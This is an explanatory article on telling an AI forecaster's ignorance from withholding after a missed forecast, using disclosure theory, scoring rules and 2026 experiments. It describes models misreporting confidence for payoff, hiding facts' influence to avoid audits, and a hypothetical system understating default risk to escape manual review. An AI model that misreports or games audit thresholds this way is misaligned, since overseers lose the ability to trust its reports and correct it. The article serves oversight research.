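# Telling ignorance from withholding when an AI fails to predict an event

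## What a missed forecast can mean

A language-model forecaster is an AI system that answers plain-language questions about future events with probabilities. Investors already use such systems. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates how likely an announced company merger is to go through, to support the decisions of analysts and portfolio managers. Every forecaster sometimes misses, which means it gives a low probability to an event that then happens. After some misses, the logs show that the system had retrieved documents pointing to the event.

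After a missed forecast, the people who oversee the system have to find out what went wrong. The system may have lacked the information that would have supported a higher probability (ignorance). It may have had the relevant facts but not combined them into the forecast (failure to connect). Or it may have had the information, or even the conclusion, and not reported it (withholding). These problems need very different remedies. Better search fixes ignorance but not withholding, so an overseer who confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy and keep relying on the system's probabilities.

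### How a language model arrives at a probability

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text that ends at a date called the training cutoff. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives developers' stated cutoffs of April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These dates are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date in November. They concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the planned meeting in October. Either way, a model's statement that it has no information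 is weak evidence that it doesn't know.

A model can receive news from after its training cutoff only through the prompt, usually from a search tool. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and let eight models search screened web pages and a news archive, with at most 100 searches and page reads per question. Retrieval improved the accuracy of all eight, but they used it very differently. An archive search returned only the opening of each document, and the model had to open the page to read the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 opened fewer than one page per question on average. A document can therefore appear in a retrieval log even though the model received only its first lines.

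Larger systems put more steps between the document and the forecast. In the merger system of Jajal and colleagues, twelve research agents, each a language model with its own search tools, research topics such as financing, regulation and share ownership. The program joins their write-ups into one text, typically 7,000 to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A separate model reads that text and produces five forecasts, and the system uses the median as its answer. If a research agent finds a fact but leaves it out of its write-up, that fact never reaches the forecasting model.

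Most current models write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work towards an answer, before giving a forecast. The trace is not a full record of how the forecast came about, because much of the forecast is in place before the trace begins. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by making a forecasting model answer at once, with an empty trace. On 67% of the test questions, the model gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly differed.

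The probability a model gives may be a default rather than a judgement about the particular event. The forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requires a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and instructs a model that cannot answer to give the base rate, which is how often events of that kind generally happen. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the model judged the event or fell back on the base rate.

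### How good the forecasts are

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. On yes-or-no questions, the score is a hundred times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened, so the lead fell from a relative difference of roughly 22% in 2025 to about a quarter of one percent in summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer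 round.

Other comparisons agree, with reservations. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems probably match people with outstanding forecasting records on its own benchmark. But it last collected those people's predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old verdict that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but de Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.

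Forecasts as accurate as the experts' still have a lot of error. On Wang and colleagues' 287 questions, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who answers 50% every time. On 76 questions, the models did worse on average than this constant forecast, with or without retrieval.

### A supplier that defaults

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI system to monitor its suppliers. The system gives one supplier a 4% chance of defaulting on its debts within six months, but the supplier defaults in the third month. The retrieval log contains two documents that had pointed to a default: a registry filing showing that the supplier had pledged its unpaid invoices to a new lender, and a trade-press report that its largest customer had moved a contract elsewhere.

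The 4% forecast by itself proves very little. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how clearly the evidence pointed to it (hindsight bias), which can make the log look more damning than it is. Events correctly given a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, so a bank with 500 such forecasts should expect about 20 defaults. If the defaults were independent, any total between about 12 and 28 would be unremarkable, but suppliers in one industry tend to fail together, so the real range is wider.

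The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The supplier forecast scores (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, which is close to the worst possible score. If the supplier had survived, the same forecast would have scored 0.0016. If 25 events are each forecast at 4% and one of them happens, the average score is 0.038. Forecasting 50% for every event would score 0.25.

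Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is well informed. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate who is more likely to be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

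Good calibration over the bank's 500 suppliers makes it more believable that the 4% forecast was sincere and the default was bad luck. But calibration cannot rule out withholding in a particular case, because three or four suppressed warnings would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation around 20 defaults.

Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that the system gave a randomly chosen supplier that defaulted a higher probability of default than a randomly chosen one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures how well the system ranks suppliers, but it does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. It can also be used to evaluate any detector, including one meant to separate withheld forecasts from honest ones.

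### Five explanations

Each of the five explanations below would produce the same 4%. They differ in what else should be true.

| Explanation | What happened in the supplier case | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecast, unlikely outcome | 4% was a fair reading of all the evidence, including the two documents | Competent analysts who do not know the outcome also land near 4% with the full file |
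| Ignorance | The log lists the documents, but their decisive content never reached the model that gave the number | The probability stays low however anyone asks, and rises once the missing facts are in the prompt |
| Failure to connect | The model received both facts and did not combine them | The model can state each fact, and the probability rises when someone sets them side by side |
| Misreporting without an aim | The model's working estimate was above 4%, and a habit or an instruction pulled the stated number down | The same distortion runs through unrelated questions, whoever gains or loses by the answer |
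| Strategic withholding | The estimate was above 4%, and the system stated 4% because of what it expected the bank to do with a higher number | With the evidence fixed, the number moves when the expected consequences of the answer change |

Jajal and colleagues come closest to counting how often each cause occurs. They took the 100 worst errors of their merger forecaster and had another model, GPT-5, assign each a main cause. In 60 cases, the prompt lacked a decisive fact or contained an outdated or incorrect one. For example, the system gave a 95% chance of a good outcome to a deal that failed. Its prompt did not mention a cap on certain shareholder payouts that would automatically end the merger if breached. In 20 cases, the fact was in the prompt but the model gave it too little weight. In 17, the model identified the right risks but quantified them incorrectly. Three errors came from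 shocks that nobody could plausibly have foreseen, and none came from an invented fact.

These proportions make ignorance the first explanation to consider, but the team had switched off open-web search to keep later information out of the test, and this must have increased the number of missing facts. The sorting scheme also had no category for a conclusion that the model reached but left out, so such a case would have been counted among the under-weighted facts or the wrong numbers.

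Ignorance greatly reduces accuracy. In a study by Sarfati and colleagues, the main model answered 86 to 94% of questions correctly when the retrieved articles contained the answer, and 26 to 33% when they did not. A false memory can do more harm than a missing one. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested how well four models recalled settled prediction-market questions. They then compared the models' forecasts on similar open questions with the market price, because the outcomes were not yet known. Forecasts strayed from the price where the models had no memory of the similar past events (a regression coefficient of 0.066), and about three times as strongly where they remembered a wrong outcome (0.200). The researchers point out that the Brier score alone cannot distinguish a cautious model that lacks information from a confident one that misremembers.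 A bank's model that wrongly remembers a parent company rescuing the supplier last year would be the second kind.

The best evidence that failure to connect is a separate problem comes from holding the documents constant. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only how a system used the evidence it had collected. Most systems have the model read all the evidence together and give one number, whereas *LEAP* elicits likelihoods and then aggregates them. This improved most measures of accuracy and calibration. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test that scores outcome, evidence and reasoning separately, also allows for agents that find useful evidence but fail to convert it into a probability. In the research records that Wang and colleagues traced, models matched evidence to questions by topic but missed the exact case. One model applied one coin's production timeline to a different coin.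 An overseer who gets a higher probability by regrouping the evidence still can't rule out withholding, because a system that suppresses a conclusion may accurately answer the smaller questions leading up to it.

A model can misreport without an aim in several ways, the plainest being poor calibration. In work by Sarfati and colleagues, a model's answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. A 4% chance of default is 96% confidence in survival, which falls in the same overconfident range, though their questions were open-ended and the supplier question is yes-or-no. Instructions can also lower the probability a model reports. Metaculus has told its in-house bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which is sensible on average but wrong for a supplier about to collapse.

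Third, a model may refuse to forecast. In two of Wang and colleagues' four set-ups, GPT-6 Astra gave no forecast on 22 of the 287 questions, mostly because it declined political questions, but it answered all 287 in the other two. Because the refusals depended on the search tools, a trained habit is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge. A system that has an answer but declines to give it, because of training or instructions, is withholding in the sense used here, even though it isn't acting strategically.

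Strategic withholding also requires an expectation about the answer's effects. Suppose the bank sends every forecast above 5% to a manual review, and training has made the system tend to avoid reviews. The system might then state 4% for a supplier it rates at 15%. Neither Jajal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues looked for this behavior, so the lack of reported cases in their work is little evidence for or against it.

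### What an overseer can examine

An overseer with black-box access can work only with the model's inputs and outputs. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually has this kind of access. It can still add a missing document to the prompt, rearrange the facts, change the stated consequences of the answer and ask the question many times, which is enough to test most of the predictions in the table. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. A bank has white-box access if it runs an openly published model on its own machines. For a closed model, whether the bank gets this access depends on the developer.

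Researchers with white-box access to a model can train a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the model's activations without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained one to estimate whether a forecast would turn out correct. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.76 for both, but the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence. The model's activations supported a better-calibrated estimate than the one it gave, which is consistent with the model misreporting its confidence for no purpose. But part of the probe's advantage may come from its training on thousands of settled questions, which taught it how often the model is right. A statistician could make some of the same correction from the model's outputs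 alone.

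## What theory says can be inferred from silence

In the early 1980s, economists worked out what a buyer can infer when a seller who may know more about a product keeps quiet. The inference depends mainly on how likely the seller was to know something. A bank whose AI forecaster gave no warning faces a similar problem, although the forecaster differs from a seller in several ways.

### When everyone knows that the sender is informed

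Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers sellers whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. Each seller knows how many apples are in the box and may be vague about the number but may not lie. Suppose buyers at first value an unlabelled box at 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling the box. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 start labelling theirs too, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unravelling. Once it is complete, buyers assume that a seller who says nothing has the worst possible box. Even a vague label reveals the number. "At least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven".

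*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any piece of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The result changes if the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A research agent that writes summaries for a forecasting model faces a similar limit, so a missing fact is much weaker evidence of concealment than if the agent could pass on the whole file.

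Unravelling also requires disclosure to have no cost. When there is a cost, senders whose news falls below a threshold withhold it, according to the review of these models in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026).

### When the sender may know nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers often don't publish earnings forecasts that would move their company's share price. In Dye's model, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager can withhold bad news and be mistaken for one who knows nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also modelled managers with no information alongside those who disclose or withhold what they know.

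A simple case shows how much a bank can infer from an analyst's silence. Suppose a supplier's soundness is a number between 0 (about to fail) and 1 (perfectly safe), with every value equally likely. The analyst learns the value with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The analyst can prove a known value to the bank but cannot prove ignorance, and wants the bank's estimate of the supplier's soundness to be as high as possible.

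An informed analyst discloses any value above some threshold t and stays silent below it. The silent analysts are then a mixture. Some know nothing, which has probability 1 − p, and the average value in their case is ½. The others are hiding a value below t, which has probability p·t, and the average value in their case is t/2. The bank's estimate after silence is the average over the whole mixture. An analyst whose value is exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so that estimate must equal t:

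t = [(1 − p)·½ + p·t·(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The share of silences due to withholding is p·t / (1 − p + p·t), which simplifies to 1 − √(1 − p).

| Chance that the analyst is informed (p) | Threshold, and the bank's estimate after silence (t) | Share of informed analysts who stay silent | Share of silences that are withholding |
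|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

When analysts are more likely to have evidence (a higher p), those who have it withhold it less often, but an analyst who stays silent is more likely to be withholding. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the first effect as a general feature of Dye's model, in which a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses a larger set of it.

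Proof of access therefore raises the share of silences that the bank should attribute to withholding. The share is 29% if the bank knows only that the analyst had an even chance of being informed, and 68% if everyone knows that the chance was 90%.

The effect is even stronger if the analyst did not expect the proof. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, a higher chance that the sender was informed always makes concealment a more likely reason for silence. Suppose the analyst expected the bank to assume an even chance that the analyst was informed, and so hid everything below 0.41. If the bank later finds a log that raises that chance to 90%, it should attribute 79% of such silences to withholding.

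A later disclosure can also reveal withholding. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can recognise it when they learn bad news from another source and the manager then releases information showing that things are less bad than they feared. An overseer could look for the same pattern. If a system responds to news of a default with a reassuring fact that predates its forecast, it may have had that fact when it made the forecast, provided it hasn't searched again since.

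### Where an AI forecaster departs from the model

The model assumes that the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. The bank can look up the documents that a forecaster cites, such as a registry filing, but nobody can check whether a system that stated a probability of 4% had a working estimate of 15%, even after the supplier has defaulted. And if the prompt always requires a number, the system is never literally silent. A system that withholds a warning gives an ordinary low number, perhaps the base rate, and so does a system that has no relevant information.

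The assumption that nobody can prove ignorance is too pessimistic for AI. A manager can hardly prove that they never saw a report, but a bank can log every text that enters its AI model and rerun a saved copy with the decisive fact added or removed. It is harder to rule out that the model learned the fact in training.

The analyst in the theoretical model either knows the supplier's soundness or doesn't, but a language model can have both documents and fail to connect them. So p in the formula has to be the chance that the system reached the conclusion, not just that it had the documents. If the language model certainly had the documents but would combine them correctly only 60% of the time, p is 0.6 and withholding accounts for 37% of silences.

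The model's most doubtful assumption is that every informed sender withholds whenever it benefits from doing so. If only one analyst in ten would ever withhold and the others always report what they know, the share of silences that are due to withholding falls from 68% to 27% when p is 0.9. The bank also has to know in which direction the sender would slant its reports. A salesman wants a high estimate, but training may have pushed a forecaster's numbers up, down or not at all. If the bank can't tell which, it can't treat silence as a sign of bad news. The model also leaves out any legal duty to disclose.

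### What a positive test is worth

An overseer can test for withholding, but the value of a positive result depends heavily on how common withholding is. Suppose that 2% of a system's misses involve withholding, and that a test flags 80% of those misses and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 misses, the test flags 16 of the 20 that involve withholding and 98 of the 980 that don't. Only 16 of the 114 flagged misses, or about 14%, involve withholding. A negative result lowers the chance that a miss involves withholding from 2% to about 0.5%.

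If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag on average 12.8 of the 16 real cases and 9.8 of the 98 false alarms. The chance of withholding after two positive results would then be about 57%, and a third independent positive would raise it to 91%. A single test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would do about as well as two tests, giving 62%.

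Tests on the same model rarely have independent errors, because one innocent fault can trigger several of them. A model that fails to connect two facts will give a higher probability when someone sets them side by side, and its original forecast may also be inconsistent with its answers to related questions. Both results look like withholding, but weak reasoning explains both. Asking the same question many times doesn't solve this, since every run uses the same weights. If half of the first test's false alarms also triggered the second test, two positive results would imply a 21% chance of withholding, instead of the 57% implied if the errors were independent. Negative results are often correlated too, because a system that can hide a conclusion from one kind of questioning may be able to hide it from another.

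Measurements can also share an error that comes from the analysis. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) studied how precisely language models pass on a number that only they can see. The researchers' software initially converted each message into a single number, reading "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. As a result, it classed GPT-5.5 as dividing the scale into only two ranges, although 80% of the model's messages in that condition used a correct seven-range scheme. The pipeline was internally consistent, so no check within it could have revealed the mistake. The researchers resolved the question by counting the correct ranges in the raw messages. An overseer likewise learns most from a second test that works very differently from the first.

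The 2% is only an illustration, because the count of the merger forecaster's errors had no category for withholding. If access records and other evidence had already raised the chance of withholding to 20%, one positive test result would raise it to 67%. It therefore makes sense to establish what information the system had before testing whether it hid any.

### Why scoring rules do not guarantee honesty

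Nobody can verify a probability directly, but anyone can check whether the event happened. Grossman discusses a similar problem with cars. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a guarantee of quality. Scoring rules do something similar for forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states r, the expected score is

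q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is zero only if r equals q. Any misstatement therefore makes the expected score worse.

This works only if the forecaster has no stake in the decision. Suppose again that the system tends to avoid the manual reviews that forecasts above 5% trigger. If its working estimate is 15%, it can avoid review by stating 5%, which worsens its expected score by 0.01. If its working estimate is 6%, stating 5% worsens its expected score by only 0.0001. The system does better by understating the risk if avoiding review is worth more to it than the loss in expected score.

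Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, state the general condition. If moving a report by d takes it across a cutoff and brings a benefit b, and the Brier score has weight η in the forecaster's payoff, then misreporting pays whenever

b > η·d²

A heavier weight on the score shrinks the zone around the cutoff where misreporting pays, but no finite weight eliminates it.

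They also tested this with language models that competed for a coordinator's attention. Six agents stated their confidence in their own contributions, and the coordinator selected the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers kept each contribution and its evidence fixed and changed only the payoff described to the models. When the only payoff was for being selected, average confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

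One remedy is to charge each agent exactly what it gains from being selected, which cancels its stake in selection. In a further experiment, software told the models the expected payoff of every possible report. With the Brier score alone, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff, and adding the charge reduced this to 2.1%. But the designer must know how large the benefit is, and leaving even a small part of it uncharged can bring back misreporting near the cutoff. A platform that provides the benefit itself can know its size, but a bank has no such figure for a preference that a model picked up in training.

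Drawing on earlier work, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) note in *The Confidence Game* that proper scores can also fail when the decision affects the outcome. If the bank reacts to a 15% forecast by cancelling its orders, it may push the supplier into default. The score then partly reflects what the bank did.

### How language models respond to incentives

Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models readily follow an incentive when the prompt makes it plain, but rarely work out a less obvious one. The clearest case of misreporting comes from a game by Arghal and colleagues, in which a user can either do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent privately knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns its fee even if it fails, and the user sees how it performs only when she delegates.

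The researchers prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If users expected honesty, they would blame every failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by overstating its confidence. Understating confidence can sometimes benefit the agent too, because an agent that the user turns down never reveals its failures. But this works only if users trust a low report at least as much as a high one, which requires them to believe that honest agents are a minority.

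The team then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it the true probability that it would succeed, so that any false report would reflect the incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on immediate income. On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It understated its confidence on only about 2% of the tasks it would probably complete. The researchers also asked the model what it expected to earn from each report, which may have drawn its attention to the money.

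On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when the researchers asked directly and by 0.192 in the game. Its reports also became less informative in the game, as the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. An overseer can correct for consistent exaggeration but cannot recover lost information. The researchers calculated that, given the model's behaviour in the first experiment, a trusting user would lose 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the model misreported would still suffer 71% of that loss.

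The choice of what to audit can create its own incentive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had models answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each fact in the prompt had influenced the answer. The auditor checks a rating by replacing the fact three times and counting how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared gap between the rating and that frequency.

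Three trials give only a rough estimate, so even a truthful rating incurs a penalty under audit. For a fact that changes the answer half the time, the expected penalty is (0.5 × 0.5)/3, or about 0.083. If the auditor concentrates on the facts that the model rates as important, a rating of zero avoids both the audit and the penalty.

The team calculated what a purely self-interested agent would do in 4,000 cases. When the chance of an audit rose with the rating, the agent rated 36.9% of the facts at zero, hiding their influence. When audits did not depend on the ratings, it always told the truth. Setting aside 10% of the audit budget for checks that did not depend on the ratings made about 98% of its ratings truthful. Paying a bonus for each reported fact that the auditor checked led the agent to exaggerate the influence of irrelevant facts.

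The 10% figure won't suit every system. Suppose two facts out of five each change the answer half the time. By the researchers' formula, unconditional checks would have to take up more than 45% of the budget before honest ratings did better than rating every fact at zero. With thirty replacements per check instead of three, 8% would be enough. A bank that reviews only forecasts above 5% has made the same mistake as the first auditor, because a system can avoid review by giving a low number. The bank can reduce the incentive to do this by also reviewing a random sample of low forecasts.

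Real models followed the incentive reliably only when it was explicit. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under the first audit rule and truth under the second. They adapted much less when the prompt described the audit rule and left them to work out the best choice. Some under-reporting appeared without any such incentive. When asked only for honest ratings on questions about social bias, models often understated the influence of details such as race, gender and age.

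Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether models would become vague when their interests differed from the user's. They used Crawford and Sobel's (1982) standard model of biased advice, in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a receiver a free message that nobody can verify. The receiver wants to act on the true number, but the adviser wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias. In theory, the adviser can credibly convey only a range that contains the number, and a larger bias allows fewer ranges. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven ranges, while a bias of 0.12 allows only two, one below 0.26 and one above it.

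The researchers made 39,569 calls to eight models. Without hints about ranges, the models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows this can subtract the bias. At the largest bias, the messages scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means they reveal everything, compared with 0.18 in theory. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

Some of the models could produce the strategic answer. When the prompt gave the number of ranges, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20 to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may have been recalling a textbook formula rather than working the answer out. Vagueness would not have helped the models, because the receiver was a statistical procedure already fitted to each adviser's messages. Giving the models the number of ranges worsened their own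 results in 29 of 32 conditions. Their openness is therefore weak evidence of how open a forecaster would be if it gained from a vague or low answer. An overseer would have to test that by changing the stakes in the prompt.

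## Records of what evidence the system had

An inquiry into a missed forecast begins with the information the system had before it answered. The overseer can check search logs, the exact prompt, the model's training cutoff and sometimes the training data. Collecting these quickly helps, because publishers edit web pages and developers withdraw old models.

### Search logs

A search log with timestamps records each query, the results and the pages that the system opened. It proves that a document was available to the system at a certain time, but not what the document said, unless the log also keeps the text. If the system failed to predict a supplier's default, someone who opens the link afterwards may find a paragraph that the publisher added later, and wrongly conclude that the system had ignored a clear warning.

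Repeating the search later with a date limit doesn't reliably show what evidence the system had, because the results can include later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested date limits on 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes. They limited Google to pages dated before each question opened and collected 38,879 pages, a third of which contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page strongly pointed to the outcome, and for 41% at least one page revealed it. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. All these figures are approximate, because a language model graded the pages and its grades matched human ones on only 76% of a sample.

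Some publishers had updated old pages without changing the date. Other pages carried a wrong date, or showed an old article beside current headlines. A page could also reveal later information by what it left out. One timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which almost settled the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Leaks like these make the available evidence look much stronger than it was. On 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer, a forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.108 when given the pages that leaked heavily and 0.242 when given clean pages, which is barely better than answering 50% every time.

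Paleka and colleagues add that search engines rank old pages with current algorithms, so a warning probably ranks higher after the event than it did before. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returns the city's virology institute. Companies also revise their earlier figures. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases don't give the original numbers. A bank can avoid most of these problems by saving the text of every result when its system retrieves it.

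### The exact prompt

The full prompt sent to the model is the best evidence of what information it had. If a fact isn't in the prompt, the model can only have it from training. The saved copy has to be the final text, after the software has filled in its template and cut anything too long. In a system with several models, the overseer needs each model's prompt, since a fact can drop out between a research agent and the forecaster.

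A rented model may also receive text that the customer never sees. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the standing instructions in Anthropic's Claude app mentioned President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. A bank that saved only the text it sent would wrongly conclude that the model could not have known about the inauguration.

### Training cutoffs and training data

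Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Some cutoffs cover only the main training text and leave out later material such as user feedback. The only firm limit on what a model has seen in training is its release date, if the developer doesn't change the model afterwards.

A developer's stated cutoff can also be later than the date when a model's knowledge drops off. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their answers suddenly got worse. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model's answers got worse after September 2023. The model itself gave its cutoff as September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and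 December 2024, so its knowledge of the months in between was patchy. It also refused 47% of the questions about that period, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

If a developer has published the training data, the overseer can search it for the document. A match proves that the document was there, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the news was absent, because the same news may appear in other words or another language. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, note that it is hard to filter documents at the scale of training data. Researchers have mostly used such checks to design tests. For example, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training,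 so that a model could not answer by remembering the pairing.

### Telling a model to forget

An overseer might tell a model to ignore some piece of knowledge to find out what it would have forecast without it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (January 2026), Li and colleagues tested whether this works by giving nine models 477 resolved forecasting questions. When a question concerned an event before a model's training cutoff, they told the model to disregard anything it had learned after a set date. Other questions concerned events after the cutoff, which the model could not have known about.

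The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between feigned and true ignorance. If it had worked, the models would have forecast both sets about equally well, but their average Brier score was 0.11 on events before the cutoff and 0.24 on events after it. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the two sets, so the older questions weren't much easier.

Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models built for reasoning had the largest gaps, even though they followed the instruction best in their reasoning traces. One Gemini model estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. In its trace, it noted that such wars rarely end within a year and suggested a starting point of 10–20%, but it answered 4%. It may have known that no ceasefire came, but a sincere forecaster could also have gone below the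 starting point, so this case proves nothing by itself. The evidence is the pattern across hundreds of questions.

The researchers suggest that training rewards both correct answers and traces that follow instructions, so models learn to write acceptable reasons for answers they remember. They didn't test this explanation, but their results show that a fact's absence from a trace is poor evidence that the fact didn't affect the forecast.

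The gap also depended on the subject. It was 0.111 for geopolitical events but only 0.010 for business figures, perhaps because models retain more information about widely reported events. A supplier's default is probably more like the business questions.

Better instructions somewhat help a model answer as if it knew nothing after a pretended cutoff date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it. On questions where a later event mattered only indirectly, GPT-4o gave the answer that fitted the cutoff 51% of the time with a plain instruction and 66% with the two extra steps. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the rate was 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events. Even the best of these prompts often failed, so an overseer who needs an ignorant forecaster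 should use a model that never had the information.

### Comparing models with and without the evidence

Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff they put at January 2025, could have seen the outcomes in training, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, could not. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204.

The two models differ in much more than their cutoffs, and DeepSeek's may just be the better forecaster. It was also trained on more of that autumn's news, which would help even on questions whose outcomes it had not seen. Its cutoff is uncertain because DeepSeek doesn't publish one. Pęzik and colleagues found that the previous version, V3.1, had less knowledge of events after July 2024, but it refused most questions about that period, so its answers may understate what it had learned. They did not test V3.2.

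The comparison is more convincing because each model's score also worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A difference in general skill would not produce jumps at two different dates. But the gap between the models in late 2024 was only 0.068, so it doesn't precisely measure how much knowing the outcomes improved a model's score.

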